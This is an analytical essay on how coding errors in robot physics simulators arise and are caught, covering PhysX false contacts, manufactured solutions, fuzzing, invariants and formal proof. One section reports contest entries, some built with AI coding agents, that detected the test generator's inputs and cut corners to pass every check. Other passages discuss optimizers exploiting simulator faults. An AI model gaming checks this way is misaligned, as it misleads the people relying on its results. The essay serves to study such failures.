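To find out whether the throw caused the failures, Zhou and colleagues needed to repeat an episode exactly. Their tool, SimuGuard, records the robot's motor commands at every physics step, rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the same commands again. It replays from the start because PhysX can't fully restore its internal data about touching bodies from a state saved mid-episode, which makes the motion drift by millimeters or centimeters. On LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the tool also had to restore the warm start, the extra state variable described earlier. All 400 episodes then matched their recordings exactly, while none of the 33 that the team checked without restoring the warm start did.

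The researchers reran LingBot-VA's failed episodes that contained an artifact, in the can task and a task of stacking three bowls. In each rerun, they changed one setting a tenth of a second before the first artifact and left everything before that untouched.

| Change | Can failures that became successes | Bowl failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect contact only within 1 mm per shape, not 10 mm | 19 of 21 | 4 of 12 | 0.91 m/s |
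| Cap separation at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 7 of 12 | 1.39 m/s |
| Make the object ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 5 of 12 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 4 of 12 | 11.20 m/s |

The timing of the changes matters because applying them from the first step also rescued failures that had no artifact, so those reruns could not identify a cause. As a control, the researchers briefly applied the cap to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed. Keeping the cap on for a whole episode was a poor repair because it raised LingBot-VA's success rate in the can task but cut it from 90% to 50% in another basket task.

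Nvidia had already changed the constant from $2^{-23}$ to $2^{-46}$ in PhysX 5.4.0, which lowers the limit for a right triangle with equal short sides from about 19 millimeters to about a third of a millimeter. But SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin uses, kept the older version of PhysX in its later releases. Zhou and colleagues changed only this constant and fed recorded positions to the contact routine outside the simulator. All 20 false contacts they had traced disappeared, and four real contacts kept their depth.

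New episodes in the repaired engine gave similar results. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 in 100 episodes, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. A second policy, HyVLA, went from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's successes hardly changed, going from 721 to 719 out of 780. The improvement from 89 to 98 is weak evidence by itself. Of the starting scenes that both sets of episodes shared, LingBot-VA succeeded in eight only with the repair and in two only without it, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The drop in artifacts is much harder to explain by chance.

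This artifact was not an exploit, because it mostly hurt the policies' performance. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on the five container tasks, 40 contained the artifact. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration, which uses the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. The can or another object was also thrown in 19 successful episodes, and sometimes it landed back in the basket, but no policy had learned to make this happen. Zhou and colleagues studied evaluation, not training, so they did not test whether an optimizer would use the false contact. A reward for throwing objects far would give an optimizer an incentive to use it.

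### Which part was the bug

An advocate of the fourth view can argue that even this constant is ambiguous. The code discarded triangles below a fixed size, as somebody had decided it should, so the false contact can be called the result of a modeling approximation whose constant had an unfortunate value. It can also be called a coding error, because the routine is supposed to find the distance between two shapes and got it wrong.

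The second description is better, because geometry determines the distance between two shapes, whatever a developer intended. The one-step removal is different, because it worked as Nvidia documents and the new constant doesn't affect it. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the two actually overlapped by 32 millimeters. PhysX shot the light cube away at 63 meters per second, nearly five times the speed that falling could explain, with both the old constant and the new one. Throwing the can required both departures, an overlap that didn't exist and a rule that removes overlaps in one step.

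Some errors are neither coding errors nor modeling approximations. Of the 2,000 starting scenes stored with LIBERO, 650 have objects embedded up to 37.7 millimeters deep in the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 meters per second. The equations and the code may be as intended, but the numbers in the scene files are wrong. The effect on scores was small, since the objects come to rest before the policy acts.

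### Why the model and the program are hard to separate

Philosophers of science have given a more general reason to doubt the line. Verification followed by validation assumes that the mathematical model exists before the program and stays fixed while programmers implement it. In *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010), Eric Winsberg argued that scientists rarely work this way. They choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, adjust the equations when the program goes wrong, and judge equations and numerical methods together by their results. They seldom have separate reasons for trusting that the program solves the equations and that the equations fit the world.

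MuJoCo's soft contact fits this description, since the difficulty of computing hard contact helped shape the physics. No earlier, purely physical model existed for the program to depart from.

Johannes Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) made a stronger claim in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism*. They argued that researchers often can't trace a wrong result to one part of a large climate model, because the parts interact constantly and programmers adjust some of them to make up for the faults of others. The fitted damping of −40, which hid a reversed sign, is a small example of such an adjustment.

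The PhysX case gives this argument some support. The constant affected the false contacts and every ordinary one, including those made while the robot was gripping the can. With the new value, replays of four episodes departed from their recordings thousands of steps before the throw, so the researchers couldn't compare old and new episodes step by step and had to run fresh ones.

But they also ran the contact routine outside the engine on recorded positions and found the fault there. They could do this because the distance between two shapes is defined independently of the rest of the simulator. Many parts of a physics engine are like this, such as the conversion between two ways of writing a rotation. Entanglement is probably a serious obstacle for friction coefficients and contact settings, which people tune until the motion looks right, and a minor one for geometry.

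### What the simulator is for

Even a complete specification would not settle which departures from it matter, because that depends on the simulator's purpose. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) separate two purposes that reinforcement-learning papers often mix. Some researchers want to solve a simulator, for example to find the best player of a game or the best controller for a simulated plant. Others use the simulator as a proxy for learning in deployment, where an agent has one world and can't undo its mistakes.

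In a simulator, an algorithm can do things that are impossible in deployment, such as running many copies at once, returning to any earlier state, and trying several actions from the same situation. Go-Explore returned to earlier states of Atari games to explore them, and some researchers called this cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that it was cheating only if the games were a proxy. In their own experiment with a simple car-on-a-hill task, a learner that restarted from random states for the first 2 million steps learned a better policy than one that never did, and it kept its advantage after the restarts stopped. There is nothing wrong with restarting this way if the goal is to solve that task.

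Vandergrift and colleagues' distinction extends naturally to errors in the physics, though they don't discuss these and set aside the case of training in simulation for use on a real robot. If a simulator doesn't represent anything else, it can't be inaccurate, and no behavior in it is an exploit. A researcher who wants the highest score on one version of Q\*bert can accept the endless points as a solution, but one who uses the game to compare how well algorithms learn games should not.

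Baker and colleagues wanted to show that competition leads agents through a series of strategies and counterstrategies. Box surfing serves that purpose about as well as climbing a ramp does. If a warehouse company used the same environment code to train robots, surfing would be an error.

Papers often leave unclear whether the purpose is to solve the simulator or to use it as a proxy for another system. Vandergrift and colleagues mention Dreamer, an algorithm that plays Minecraft. Dreamer does a lot of extra work to learn its own model of the game, which makes sense if the game is a proxy, since otherwise it could plan with the game itself. But it trains on 64 copies of Minecraft at once, which makes sense only for solving a simulator. Vandergrift and colleagues ask researchers to state their purpose, which would take one sentence per paper. Simulator developers could similarly state which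 system an environment represents and over what range of speeds and forces.

### Clear cases

Some errors are clearly bugs even without a written specification, although other cases are unclear. No purpose or manual could justify a damper that speeds up whatever it is attached to, and the word "damping" is enough of a specification to call the reversed sign a bug. Feldt's simulated aircraft brake, which treated an enormous force as zero, is an equally clear case. A program can also reveal an error by contradicting itself. In one LIBERO episode, MuJoCo registered a contact 242.8 millimeters deep between a mug and a microwave's plate, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimeters. These values can hardly both be right.

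Supporters of the fourth view can accept all of this and say that the clear cases are those in which everybody shares the same unwritten specification, and that an optimizer will also find many cases in which people don't. This weaker claim is right, and it affects any count of how many exploits are bugs. Take the four hide-and-seek tricks: surfing, endless running, removing ramps, and launching off ramps. Someone who follows Baker and colleagues' description of the agents would find no coding error in the first two and perhaps one or two in the others. Someone who assumes that agents should move as people do could count four, and neither person would have misread the code. Anyone who claims that most exploits are bugs, or that few are, therefore needs to state what they took as the specification.

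### A sorting test

Most disputes of this kind are about a particular behavior, and an experiment can often settle them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make the code match its documentation, or match the mathematical definition of what it computes. If the behavior vanishes, it came from a coding error.
2. If it remains, make the time step smaller and the solver's tolerance tighter. If it now shrinks toward zero, it came from discretization error or from a solver that stopped too early.
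3. If it still remains, change the physics, for example by using another contact rule or a more realistic motor. If the behavior vanishes only now, it came from a modeling approximation.

The order matters because a change to the physics can hide a coding error. Capping the separation speed eliminated 18 of the 21 can failures, and a team that had started there might have blamed PhysX's contact model and never looked at the distance routine.

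| Behavior | Code matches its documentation or definition | Smaller time step | Different physics | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with reversed damping | Vanishes | | | Coding error |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Remains | Vanishes | | Discretization error |
| Gliding of a sliding body on a damped floor | Remains | Levels off at 4 mm | Vanishes | Modeling approximation |
| False overlap of can and basket | Vanishes | | | Coding error |
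| Violent removal of a real overlap | Remains | Gets faster for a given overlap | Vanishes with a low enough cap | Modeling approximation |
| Box surfing | Remains, under the published description | Remains | Vanishes if agents can push only from the floor | Modeling approximation |

In the fifth row, the engine moves a body a given distance in one step, so halving the time step doubles the speed. Smaller steps may also prevent some overlaps from forming. The entries for box surfing and for the time step in that row follow from the mechanisms described above, not from experiments.

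The can's flight out of the basket has no row of its own because it needed two causes, and removing either one stops the flight or slows it greatly. The test sorts causes, and a single behavior may have several. After the first change that works, it is therefore worth restoring the original code and trying the later steps separately.

The test also needs a careful comparison, because a replay with contact can change for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. Zhou and colleagues introduced the change shortly before the event and also applied it to unaffected episodes as a control, and both precautions are worth copying. For an exploit, developers should also train a new policy after the change, since replaying the old one tests only a single trick.

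The first step gives no answer when the documentation doesn't cover the question and no mathematical definition applies. Somebody then has to write the missing rule, such as "agents can push only while touching the floor", and after that the code either complies or doesn't. The choice of rule is partly arbitrary, as the fourth view holds, but developers have to make it only once for each question.

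A behavior that survives all three steps, including a change to much more realistic physics, may not be an error. Sims's tall creatures that fell over to gain speed would pass every step.

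## How many coding errors testing finds

The sorting test applies only to behavior that somebody has already noticed. To find coding errors before an optimizer does, developers have to run the simulator on inputs they choose and judge whether the results are right. For most inputs, nobody knows the right result. *Is my code correct?* (University of York, 2016) points out that people run such code only to find answers they don't already have.

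Developers can partly get around this by checking a simulator against textbook cases, such as a falling ball, but code that handles a falling ball may still fail when four feet land at once. They can also compare two simulators. *PHYFU*'s developers considered this but decided against it, because engines use different material models and time-stepping methods and so disagree even when neither contains a coding error. Wu and Mitchell write in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* that the expected answer and the output of numerical software are both approximate, so testers usually decide by hand how large a difference counts as a failure. Small coding errors can pass if the tolerance is too generous, and correct code can fail if it is too strict.

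Nobody can say what share of a real simulator's coding errors testing finds, because nobody knows how many there are. Researchers can measure the share directly only for errors they plant themselves.

### Choosing the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions gives testers an exact answer to a complicated problem. They choose the answer first and then change the problem so that the answer is correct.

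Suppose a damper with a coefficient of 1 slows a 1-kilogram cart, so that the cart's speed obeys $\dot v = -v$. The tester chooses the solution $v(t) = t^2$, which no damped cart would follow by itself. This speed changes at a rate of $2t$, while the damper alone would change it at a rate of $-t^2$. The difference between the two is called the source term:

$$s(t) = 2t + t^2.$$

A cart that also receives this push obeys $\dot v = -v + s(t)$, and $t^2$ solves that equation exactly. The tester adds the push to the program's input, starts the cart from rest and compares the computed speed after one second with the exact value, 1 meter per second. Then the tester repeats the run with smaller time steps. The explicit Euler method gives these errors, in meters per second:

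| Time step | Error with correct code | Error with the damping sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | −0.065 | 0.534 |
| 0.05 s | −0.032 | 0.696 |
| 0.025 s | −0.016 | 0.782 |

If $E_h$ is the error at step $h$, the observed order of accuracy is

$$p = \log_2 \frac{|E_h|}{|E_{h/2}|}.$$

The correct code gives orders of 1.02 and then 1.01, close to the theoretical order of 1 for Euler's method. With the wrong sign, the error grows toward 0.87 as the steps get smaller, so the program converges to the solution of a different equation.

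The test measures how fast the error shrinks as the step gets smaller, so the tester doesn't have to decide how small an error is acceptable. It also exposes mistakes that still let the program approach the correct answer. If halving the step should divide the error by four but only divides it by two, something in the program differs from the method its developers meant to write.

The chosen solution can be physically unrealistic because verification is a purely mathematical exercise, as Roache explains in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*. The developers of PyLith, a program that simulates the deformation of the Earth's crust, routinely use the method. PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes adding the leftover term to the equations as a force on the material.

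Robot simulators already accept external forces, so a tester could choose a motion for every joint and apply the forces that should produce exactly that motion. The tester has to derive those forces independently, because if the engine's own routine computes them, a reversed damping sign will appear in both the forces and the simulation, and the two errors will cancel.

### Which planted errors the method exposed

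Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, tested the method at Sandia National Laboratories with a blind trial, in which the person looking for coding mistakes doesn't know what they are. They reported that the method can identify any mistake that affects the order of accuracy, but other mistakes could go undetected. They were nevertheless highly confident that the procedure finds every mistake that keeps a program from solving its equations correctly.

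Some mistakes that leave the order of accuracy unchanged don't affect a policy's score. A solver that takes twice as many iterations as it needs wastes time but gives the right answer. Mistakes in code that the manufactured run never executes are more serious. The cart's speed, $t^2$, is never negative, so a program that used the wrong coefficient for backward motion would still show the expected order of accuracy and pass. A solution that moves the cart both ways would expose this mistake. Salari and Knupp thought the method's main advantage was that it tests a code's capabilities in full generality, but it does so only if the tester chooses a solution that uses all of them.

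This is hard to achieve for a robot simulator because it runs different code depending on which bodies touch, and each of the 1,770 pairs of shapes in the earlier example can be touching or apart. Contact also weakens the test. When a foot lands partway through a time step, even a correct fourth-order method becomes roughly first-order, so the test wouldn't reveal a mistake with the same effect.

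Roache made a stronger claim for the method in his *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, arguing that it gives verifications "a theorem-like quality" when testers combine it with systematic grid refinement. That seems fair for smooth equations that the code treats the same way everywhere.

### PHYFU's checks based on physical laws

Testing with manufactured solutions requires knowing the simulator's equations. *PHYFU*, published in 2023, tests an engine without access to its internals. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs, and it relies on the principle that in a system without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state.

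The procedure also uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the starting state would affect the final state. Some engines compute them for use by optimizers. PHYFU simulates a starting state, shifts that state slightly, and then uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shifted state to try to make both runs end in the same final state. If the final states never match, PHYFU reports an error in the gradients. If they match but the starting states are still clearly different, it reports an error in the simulation of the motion.

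The developers tested Google's Brax, Nvidia's Warp, Stanford's Nimble, and Taichi. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one scene of its own, such as a robot arm or a soft body. Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7%) failed a check.

Correct code also has round-off and discretization error, so two final states never match exactly. PHYFU can tell a coding error from this ordinary numerical error only by using tolerances, which its developers set by hand for each engine and scene. They ran 1,000 inputs, looked for false alarms, adjusted the tolerances and repeated. Of the flagged inputs, 341 showed none of the error patterns the developers had defined, so the developers treated them as possible false alarms.

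The number of failing inputs is a poor guide to the number of coding errors, because one error can make hundreds of inputs fail. When the team published its results, it had traced seven causes with help from the engines' developers, and two of them had fixes. Nimble's contact solver applied the push between colliding objects twice when several objects collided at once, so their velocities changed by twice the correct amount. An optimizer rewarded for speed could plausibly exploit this error. Two other errors, in Taichi's compiler and in Warp's reuse of stored programs, made only the gradients wrong, which can misdirect an optimizer but doesn't change the simulated physics.

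Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it missed contacts that began and ended between checks. Its developers listed this as a bug, but it is closer to a discretization error than a coding error, since smaller steps would reduce it. One developer said the problem affects most simulators.

PHYFU found its 5,932 failures in a narrow range of simulations. It bans friction, which excludes walking and gripping. Its developers found that over 70% of randomly chosen arm poses were plainly invalid, for example with the palm below the floor, and that Brax simulated them without a warning. They therefore tested only states that the engine could reach from a valid one under random forces. A trained policy applies forces that are far from random, so it may reach states that this procedure never generates.

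### Looking for errors in video

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, judged that traditional fuzzing struggles with faults that arise from interactions between an application, its physics engine and its user. To test whether software could find such faults in video, they collected 1,000 clips from games, half of which showed a physics failure, and sorted the failures into 17 categories. Violations of gravity made up 40% of the failures, and objects passing through each other made up 13%.

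The best method for deciding whether a clip contained a failure was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 311 of the 500 faulty clips and wrongly flagged 119 of the other 500. Li and colleagues wrote different instructions for the related task of identifying the broken rule, and those scored up to 89.5%. The 69.2% came from an older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current models may well do better.

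However, these clips mostly came from players who had noticed something odd and posted it, so the test covered only failures that people can see. Walker2d's unequal feet probably looked like a slight limp at most, so they would not have appeared in such a collection.

### Equations that must always hold

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) presents a more precise diagnostic for small systems, based on invariants, which are quantities that the physics or geometry keeps fixed. For example, $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta - 1$ must equal zero for any joint angle $\theta$. The total energy of a frictionless pendulum must stay constant during a run, though it can differ between runs.

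The diagnostic has two levels. Screening evaluates each invariant of the correct system on data from the simulator under test to find which ones fail. Attribution then recovers the invariant that the faulty simulator obeys and searches for a single physical constant that would explain how it differs from the correct one. For example, if the specification requires a link mass of 1.0 but the energy formula fits a mass of 1.3, attribution identifies the mass as the incorrect constant and 1.3 as its value.

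The researchers chose fifteen faults in advance and planted them in their own reimplementation of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, and Reacher, a two-joint arm. Seven faults were wrong constants, two were missing terms in the equations, two were numerical (too large a time step) and four were errors in the reported observations, such as two values in the wrong order. On noise-free data, screening found all fifteen, named the violated constraint each time and raised no alarm on two systems without faults. Attribution identified the wrong constant in all seven cases, with a relative error of about one in ten million. With a little noise, screening still found twelve of the fifteen faults, but attribution identified the wrong constant in only two of the seven cases.

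A much simpler test also found all fifteen faults by starting a correct and a faulty simulator from the same state and comparing the results. The diagnostic's advantage is that it also identifies what is wrong. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael acknowledge this, as well as that their method requires a trusted set of invariants and doesn't cover walking robots with contact. The method found no usable invariants on two standard walking and running tasks.

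They then compared 350 pairs of releases of Gym, Gymnasium and the MuJoCo software across eleven environments. They gave both releases in each pair the same starting states and actions and found no evidence that the physics had changed. All 275 pairs in the classic control tasks matched bit for bit. Most of the other 75 pairs, which used MuJoCo, agreed to about fourteen decimal places.

In thirteen MuJoCo pairs, the releases differed by at most $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ on the first step, which is ordinary round-off, but later seemed to disagree badly. These pairs involved a pole balanced on another pole, a chaotic system in which small differences grow about tenfold every 32 steps. Somebody who compared only the end of the run could have mistaken this growth for a major change in the physics.

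The audit exposed two further problems. Reacher's observations combined joint angles from the end of a time step with a fingertip position from slightly earlier. The mismatch was about six billionths and did not affect scores, and one additional function call removed it. Acrobot's time step of 0.2 seconds was so long that numerical drift in energy hid even a 30% error in a link's length or mass. With steps of 0.05 seconds, screening could locate errors of 0.1%.

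These results are reassuring about maintenance, but they are little evidence that the code is correct, because an error present from the beginning appears in both releases. For example, comparing versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d would not have revealed its unequal feet.

A separate experiment by the same researchers suggests that training is a poor way to find wrong constants. They gave a learning algorithm a bonus based on Acrobot's energy, computed from a model with the wrong mass. With errors of up to 100%, the algorithm learned about as fast as with the correct energy.

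### A reversed sign, a dropped pair and a leaking reset

The three coding errors introduced at the start require different tests.

| Error | Tests that catch it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed damping sign | A manufactured solution in which the joint moves; an energy check on an unpowered robot | PHYFU's checks; a comparison of releases that share the error |
| Dropped collision pair | Pushing every pair together under every combination of settings; a separate overlap check | Energy and momentum checks; a manufactured solution in which the pair never touches |
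| Leaking reset | The same episode in a fresh program and after a reset | Any test that starts a fresh program for each run |

An energy check catches the reversed sign because an unpowered, damped joint must slow down. The check can still fail if the time step is so long that numerical drift hides the energy gain, as drift hid wrong constants in Acrobot. PHYFU looks for different starting states that end in the same state, so it comes closer to flagging the correct damper, which shrinks the difference between two starting speeds, than the faulty one, which enlarges it. The faulty damper's gradients also pass, because they are correct for the faulty equations.

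Checking that energy and momentum are conserved doesn't reveal the dropped pair. When two equal balls collide head-on without losing energy, they exchange velocities. If they pass through each other instead, the total energy and momentum are the same, and the video looks almost the same. Developers can find the error by pushing each of the 1,770 pairs together, which a computer can do quickly. To catch the mistaken "and" in the mask test, they also have to try settings in which only one half of the condition is true. A separate routine that measures overlaps would find missing pairs during ordinary runs, provided it doesn't share code with the collision routine.

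A reset that carries over data from the previous episode leaves the robot in a physically possible but unintended state, so no physical law is broken. To detect this error, developers can run a violent episode, reset the simulator, run a second episode with fixed commands, and compare that second episode with the same one run in a fresh program. The test can miss a leftover variable that the violent episode never changed. For instance, if none of the motors has a delay, the test won't reveal an error in clearing the delay buffers. Comparing releases from identical starting states, as Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael did, may skip the faulty reset.

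None of these tests is difficult, but each works only because somebody already had the error in mind. To find errors that nobody has thought of, developers depend on broad searches like PHYFU's, which would have missed at least the reversed sign.

### Five programs that passed every check

Unlike the programs discussed so far, a program that people or software agents develop against the test suite can look better than it is. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, November 2026) describes an audit of a contest for fast programs that run on graphics processors and compute a QR factorization, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix and an upper triangular one. The contest did not involve robots, but physics engines also depend on fast matrix routines.

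The organizers checked each entry on 22 test cases and then timed and checked it on 12 more. The winning entry was 107 times as fast as the baseline, which used Nvidia's own routine. Some contestants reported using AI coding agents, and one described more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks.

The auditors took the five fastest entries, all of which had passed every check, and ran each on 1,050 test cases. They kept the contest's generator, checker, accuracy requirements and type of processor.

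| Program | Failures in 1,050 cases | Kinds of matrix with failures, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 155 | 9 |
| Second place | 46 | 2 |
| Third place | 327 | 9 |
| Fourth place | 3 | 1 |
| Fifth place | 357 | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |

Some of these passes are unlikely to be due to chance. If the 12 scored cases had been drawn at random from the audit's cases, the fifth-place program would have passed all of them about once in 150 attempts, and the winner about once in seven. Four of the five programs contained code that checked whether an input came from one of the generator's constructions and handled it differently if so. When one of these programs detected a nearly rank-deficient batch (matrices with almost redundant columns), it factored only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

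Roache argued that only strange coding could pass a convergence test and still mislead. That is a reasonable assumption about engineers who want the right answer, but strange coding can win a contest that rewards speed. Fountoulakis and colleagues' audit exposed failures, but they note that "Tests cannot show that no more remain." Even the baseline's clean record doesn't rule out errors, because a program that failed at the fourth-place entry's rate, 3 in 1,050, would have about a 5% chance of passing 1,050 independent random cases.

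### Checking simulation code that language models write

Simulators written by language models may also look finished and give smooth, plausible results that are wrong. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) adds a software agent that checks whether the problem has a unique and stable solution, whether the numerical method converges, and how large the error can be. Yang reports that this cut silent failures, meaning wrong answers without a warning, from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases in 12 scientific fields.

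All of these figures are self-reported by a single author whose company is involved in the work. The 134 cases include 12 problems that Yang used to design the checks, and the reported failure rate for those 12 alone is also 42%. The better evidence comes from 72 tasks that 12 outside scientists submitted before the system had run any of them. The system solved 89% of these with the checks and 53% without. An independent coordinator collected the tasks, which strengthens the comparison.

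Yang's error bounds are valid only if the specification is right, and a language model also writes the specification. In an example from medical imaging, the version without the checking agent assumed that a scanner had covered 360 degrees when it had covered 180. A convergence test can't find a mistake like this, since the program may solve the wrong problem accurately. The remaining silent failures were concentrated near points where a tiny change in conditions leads to a different solution. Contact has similar points, such as when a foot barely catches or misses an edge, so the same checks might do worse on walking robots.

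### What a passed test suite supports

Passing a test suite is evidence about inputs like the ones tested. If a simulator passed tests on 80,000 random inputs, the number PHYFU generated, the rule that gave the 1% bound for 300 training runs would put its failure rate on such inputs below about one in 27,000. If one test covers about as much as one optimizer step, an optimizer that takes a billion steps could still encounter a fault that rare 37,500 times by chance. The bound would no longer apply once the optimizer learned to trigger the fault, because its inputs would no longer be like the random ones tested.

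How far a test result carries over to untested inputs depends on the code. The line that computes damping multiplies the speed by a constant, so a test at one speed is good evidence about all speeds. The PhysX distance routine behaved differently once triangles were smaller than about 2 centimeters, and tests with larger shapes could not reveal this. Robot simulators contain both kinds of code, and the contact code, where optimizers have found some of their most striking exploits, is mostly like the distance routine.

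Developers can narrow the gap by testing the states the optimizer reaches. During training, a program can compare the robot's energy gain with the work its motors have done, and use a separate routine to look for overlaps. Checking one step in a thousand gives a million checks in a billion steps, though it could miss a brief fault that the policy uses only once per episode. Checking every step and replaying the episodes in a fresh program is worthwhile for the policies that score best.

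If failing a check lowers the policy's score or ends the episode, training also optimizes the policy to pass the check, and may produce behavior that passes while still exploiting the fault. Entrants in the contest similarly tuned their programs until they passed. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training and run it only on finished policies. If they change the training because of what that check finds, it has become part of the training too, and they need a new one.

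## How far formal proof reaches into simulation code

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every input that meets its stated assumptions, including inputs nobody thought to test. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Coq (recently renamed Rocq), Isabelle or Lean, where they state definitions and theorems exactly and build each proof in small steps. A core program called the kernel checks every step. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) point out that the kernel of one proof assistant, HOL Light, is only 200 lines long, so people can check it far more easily than the proofs it handles.

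### What a theorem about a program covers

For a numerical program the theorem usually takes this form: for every input $x$ that meets the assumptions, the program finishes and its output $\hat y(x)$ satisfies

$$|\hat y(x) - y(x)| \le \varepsilon(x),$$

where $y(x)$ is the exact solution and $\varepsilon(x)$ is an explicit error bound. A manufactured solution shows how the error shrinks for one chosen case, whereas this theorem bounds the error for all of them. A true theorem can still be useless, for instance if its bound is a kilometer or if no real simulation meets its assumptions.

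Other theorems establish only a property of the output, such as "the damper never adds energy". These are often easier to prove, but they rule out fewer errors. For example, a damper that mistakenly produces no force would still satisfy this theorem.

The programmer connects a theorem to source code by writing the required conditions into the program as comments. A tool such as Frama-C then turns the program and its comments into a list of smaller statements to prove, and the program meets its specification if all of them are true. A coding error that breaks the specification makes at least one of them false, so the proof cannot be completed. A stuck proof only suggests an error, though, because the prover may be too weak to prove a true statement.

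### Theorems against a reversed sign, a dropped pair and a leaking reset

Against the reversed damping sign, the theorem in words is: for every joint speed and damping coefficient in the stated ranges, the computed force equals the specified force up to rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, with speed $v$ and coefficient $b$, that means

$$|\hat f - (-bv)| \le 2^{-53}\,|bv|,$$

provided the product is neither too large nor too small for the computer to represent accurately. Code with the wrong sign returns $+bv$ and misses by $2|bv|$, about 18 quadrillion times the allowed error. For this line the proof adds little to a test at a single speed.

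Proof is more useful against the dropped collision pair, because collision code is full of special cases. The theorem to prove is that, in every state and under every choice of settings, the candidate list contains every pair of overlapping shapes that the documented rules allow to touch. For a quick test on bounding boxes, the core of the proof is short. Two overlapping shapes share a point, and each box contains its whole shape, so the shared point lies in both boxes. The boxes therefore overlap, and the test keeps the pair. The argument fails if rounding makes a box smaller than its shape, so the program has to round its boxes outward.

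The same theorem exposes the mistaken "and" in the mask test, because the proof has to cover every setting, including those users rarely choose. The theorem allows extra pairs, so a program that lists all 1,770 pairs of 60 shapes satisfies it but runs slowly. A complete guarantee also requires proving that the geometric routine reports a contact for every overlapping pair it receives. MuJoCo's fault with one box deep inside another was in that later stage.

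A theorem against the leaking reset needs no physics. For any two earlier states $s_1$ and $s_2$, the reset function $R$ must satisfy

$$R(s_1, \text{seed}, \text{settings}) = R(s_2, \text{seed}, \text{settings}),$$

bit for bit. In words, the state after a reset depends only on the seed and the settings. The easiest way to satisfy it is to write a reset function that never receives the old state. Lean encourages this style, since its ordinary functions depend only on their arguments.

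The theorem covers only what its definition of "state" includes. If the definition omits the motors' delay buffers, the equation can hold even when old commands remain in those buffers after a reset. A reset that ignores its seed and always returns the same pose also satisfies the equation. Boldo and colleagues give a similar example, a random-number generator whose specification requires only a value between 0 and 1. A function that always returns the same number in that range would meet it.

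### A vibrating string, from the equation to the C program

The proof by Boldo and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the first to cover the whole path from a differential equation to the numbers a program produces. Their equation describes waves in one dimension, such as the displacement $p$ of a string fixed at both ends:

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial t^2} = c^2\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x^2}.$$

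The C program has a few tens of lines. It divides the string into points a distance $\Delta x$ apart and advances time in steps of $\Delta t$. With $a = (c\,\Delta t/\Delta x)^2$, it computes the next displacement of point $i$ from earlier values:

$$p_i^{k+1} = 2p_i^k - p_i^{k-1} + a\,(p_{i+1}^k - 2p_i^k + p_{i-1}^k).$$

The researchers proved that the stepped solution approaches the exact one as the steps shrink, that rounding errors stay small, and that the C code never overflows or reads outside its arrays. Together these results bound the total error at any time, averaged over the string in the root-mean-square sense, by

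$$C_e\,(\Delta x^2 + \Delta t^2) + \frac{C_\Delta}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The first term is the discretization error and the second is the rounding error, which grows as the steps get shorter because the program performs more of them. The bound is therefore tightest at a particular step size, and shorter steps loosen it.

Rounding was the harder part, because in a simple analysis the possible error doubles at every step, and after about 53 steps the bound would be as large as the string's whole displacement. The researchers showed that most rounding errors cancel, which gave a bound proportional to $(k+1)(k+2)$ after $k$ steps. For a string whose displacement never exceeds 1, the bound is about 9 billionths after 1,000 steps.

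The theorem assumes that the exact solution is smooth, that a wave crosses slightly less than one grid interval per time step, and that the step sizes stay between upper and lower limits. Under these assumptions, the proof rules out overflow. A similar proof attempt would have exposed the error in Feldt's simulated aircraft brake, where an enormous force overflowed and became zero.

The machine did not check two parts of the proof. The researchers proved one lemma only on paper, because a formal version would have needed a large body of theory about special polynomials. They also assumed that the functions that set up the initial data behave as specified. The error bound is also often much larger than the error in actual runs.

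The proof took a lot of work for such a small program. Frama-C generated 150 theorems. Automatic provers proved about 90% of the theorems about safe execution but only half of those about the program's results. The researchers wrote the remaining proofs by hand in Coq. The whole Coq development came to more than 16,000 lines, part of it generated automatically, and took several person-months. The researchers did not plan to do the same for arbitrary equations, and they thought that nobody could yet use this method to verify numerical code on the scale of a large airborne system.

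### Solvers for motion over time

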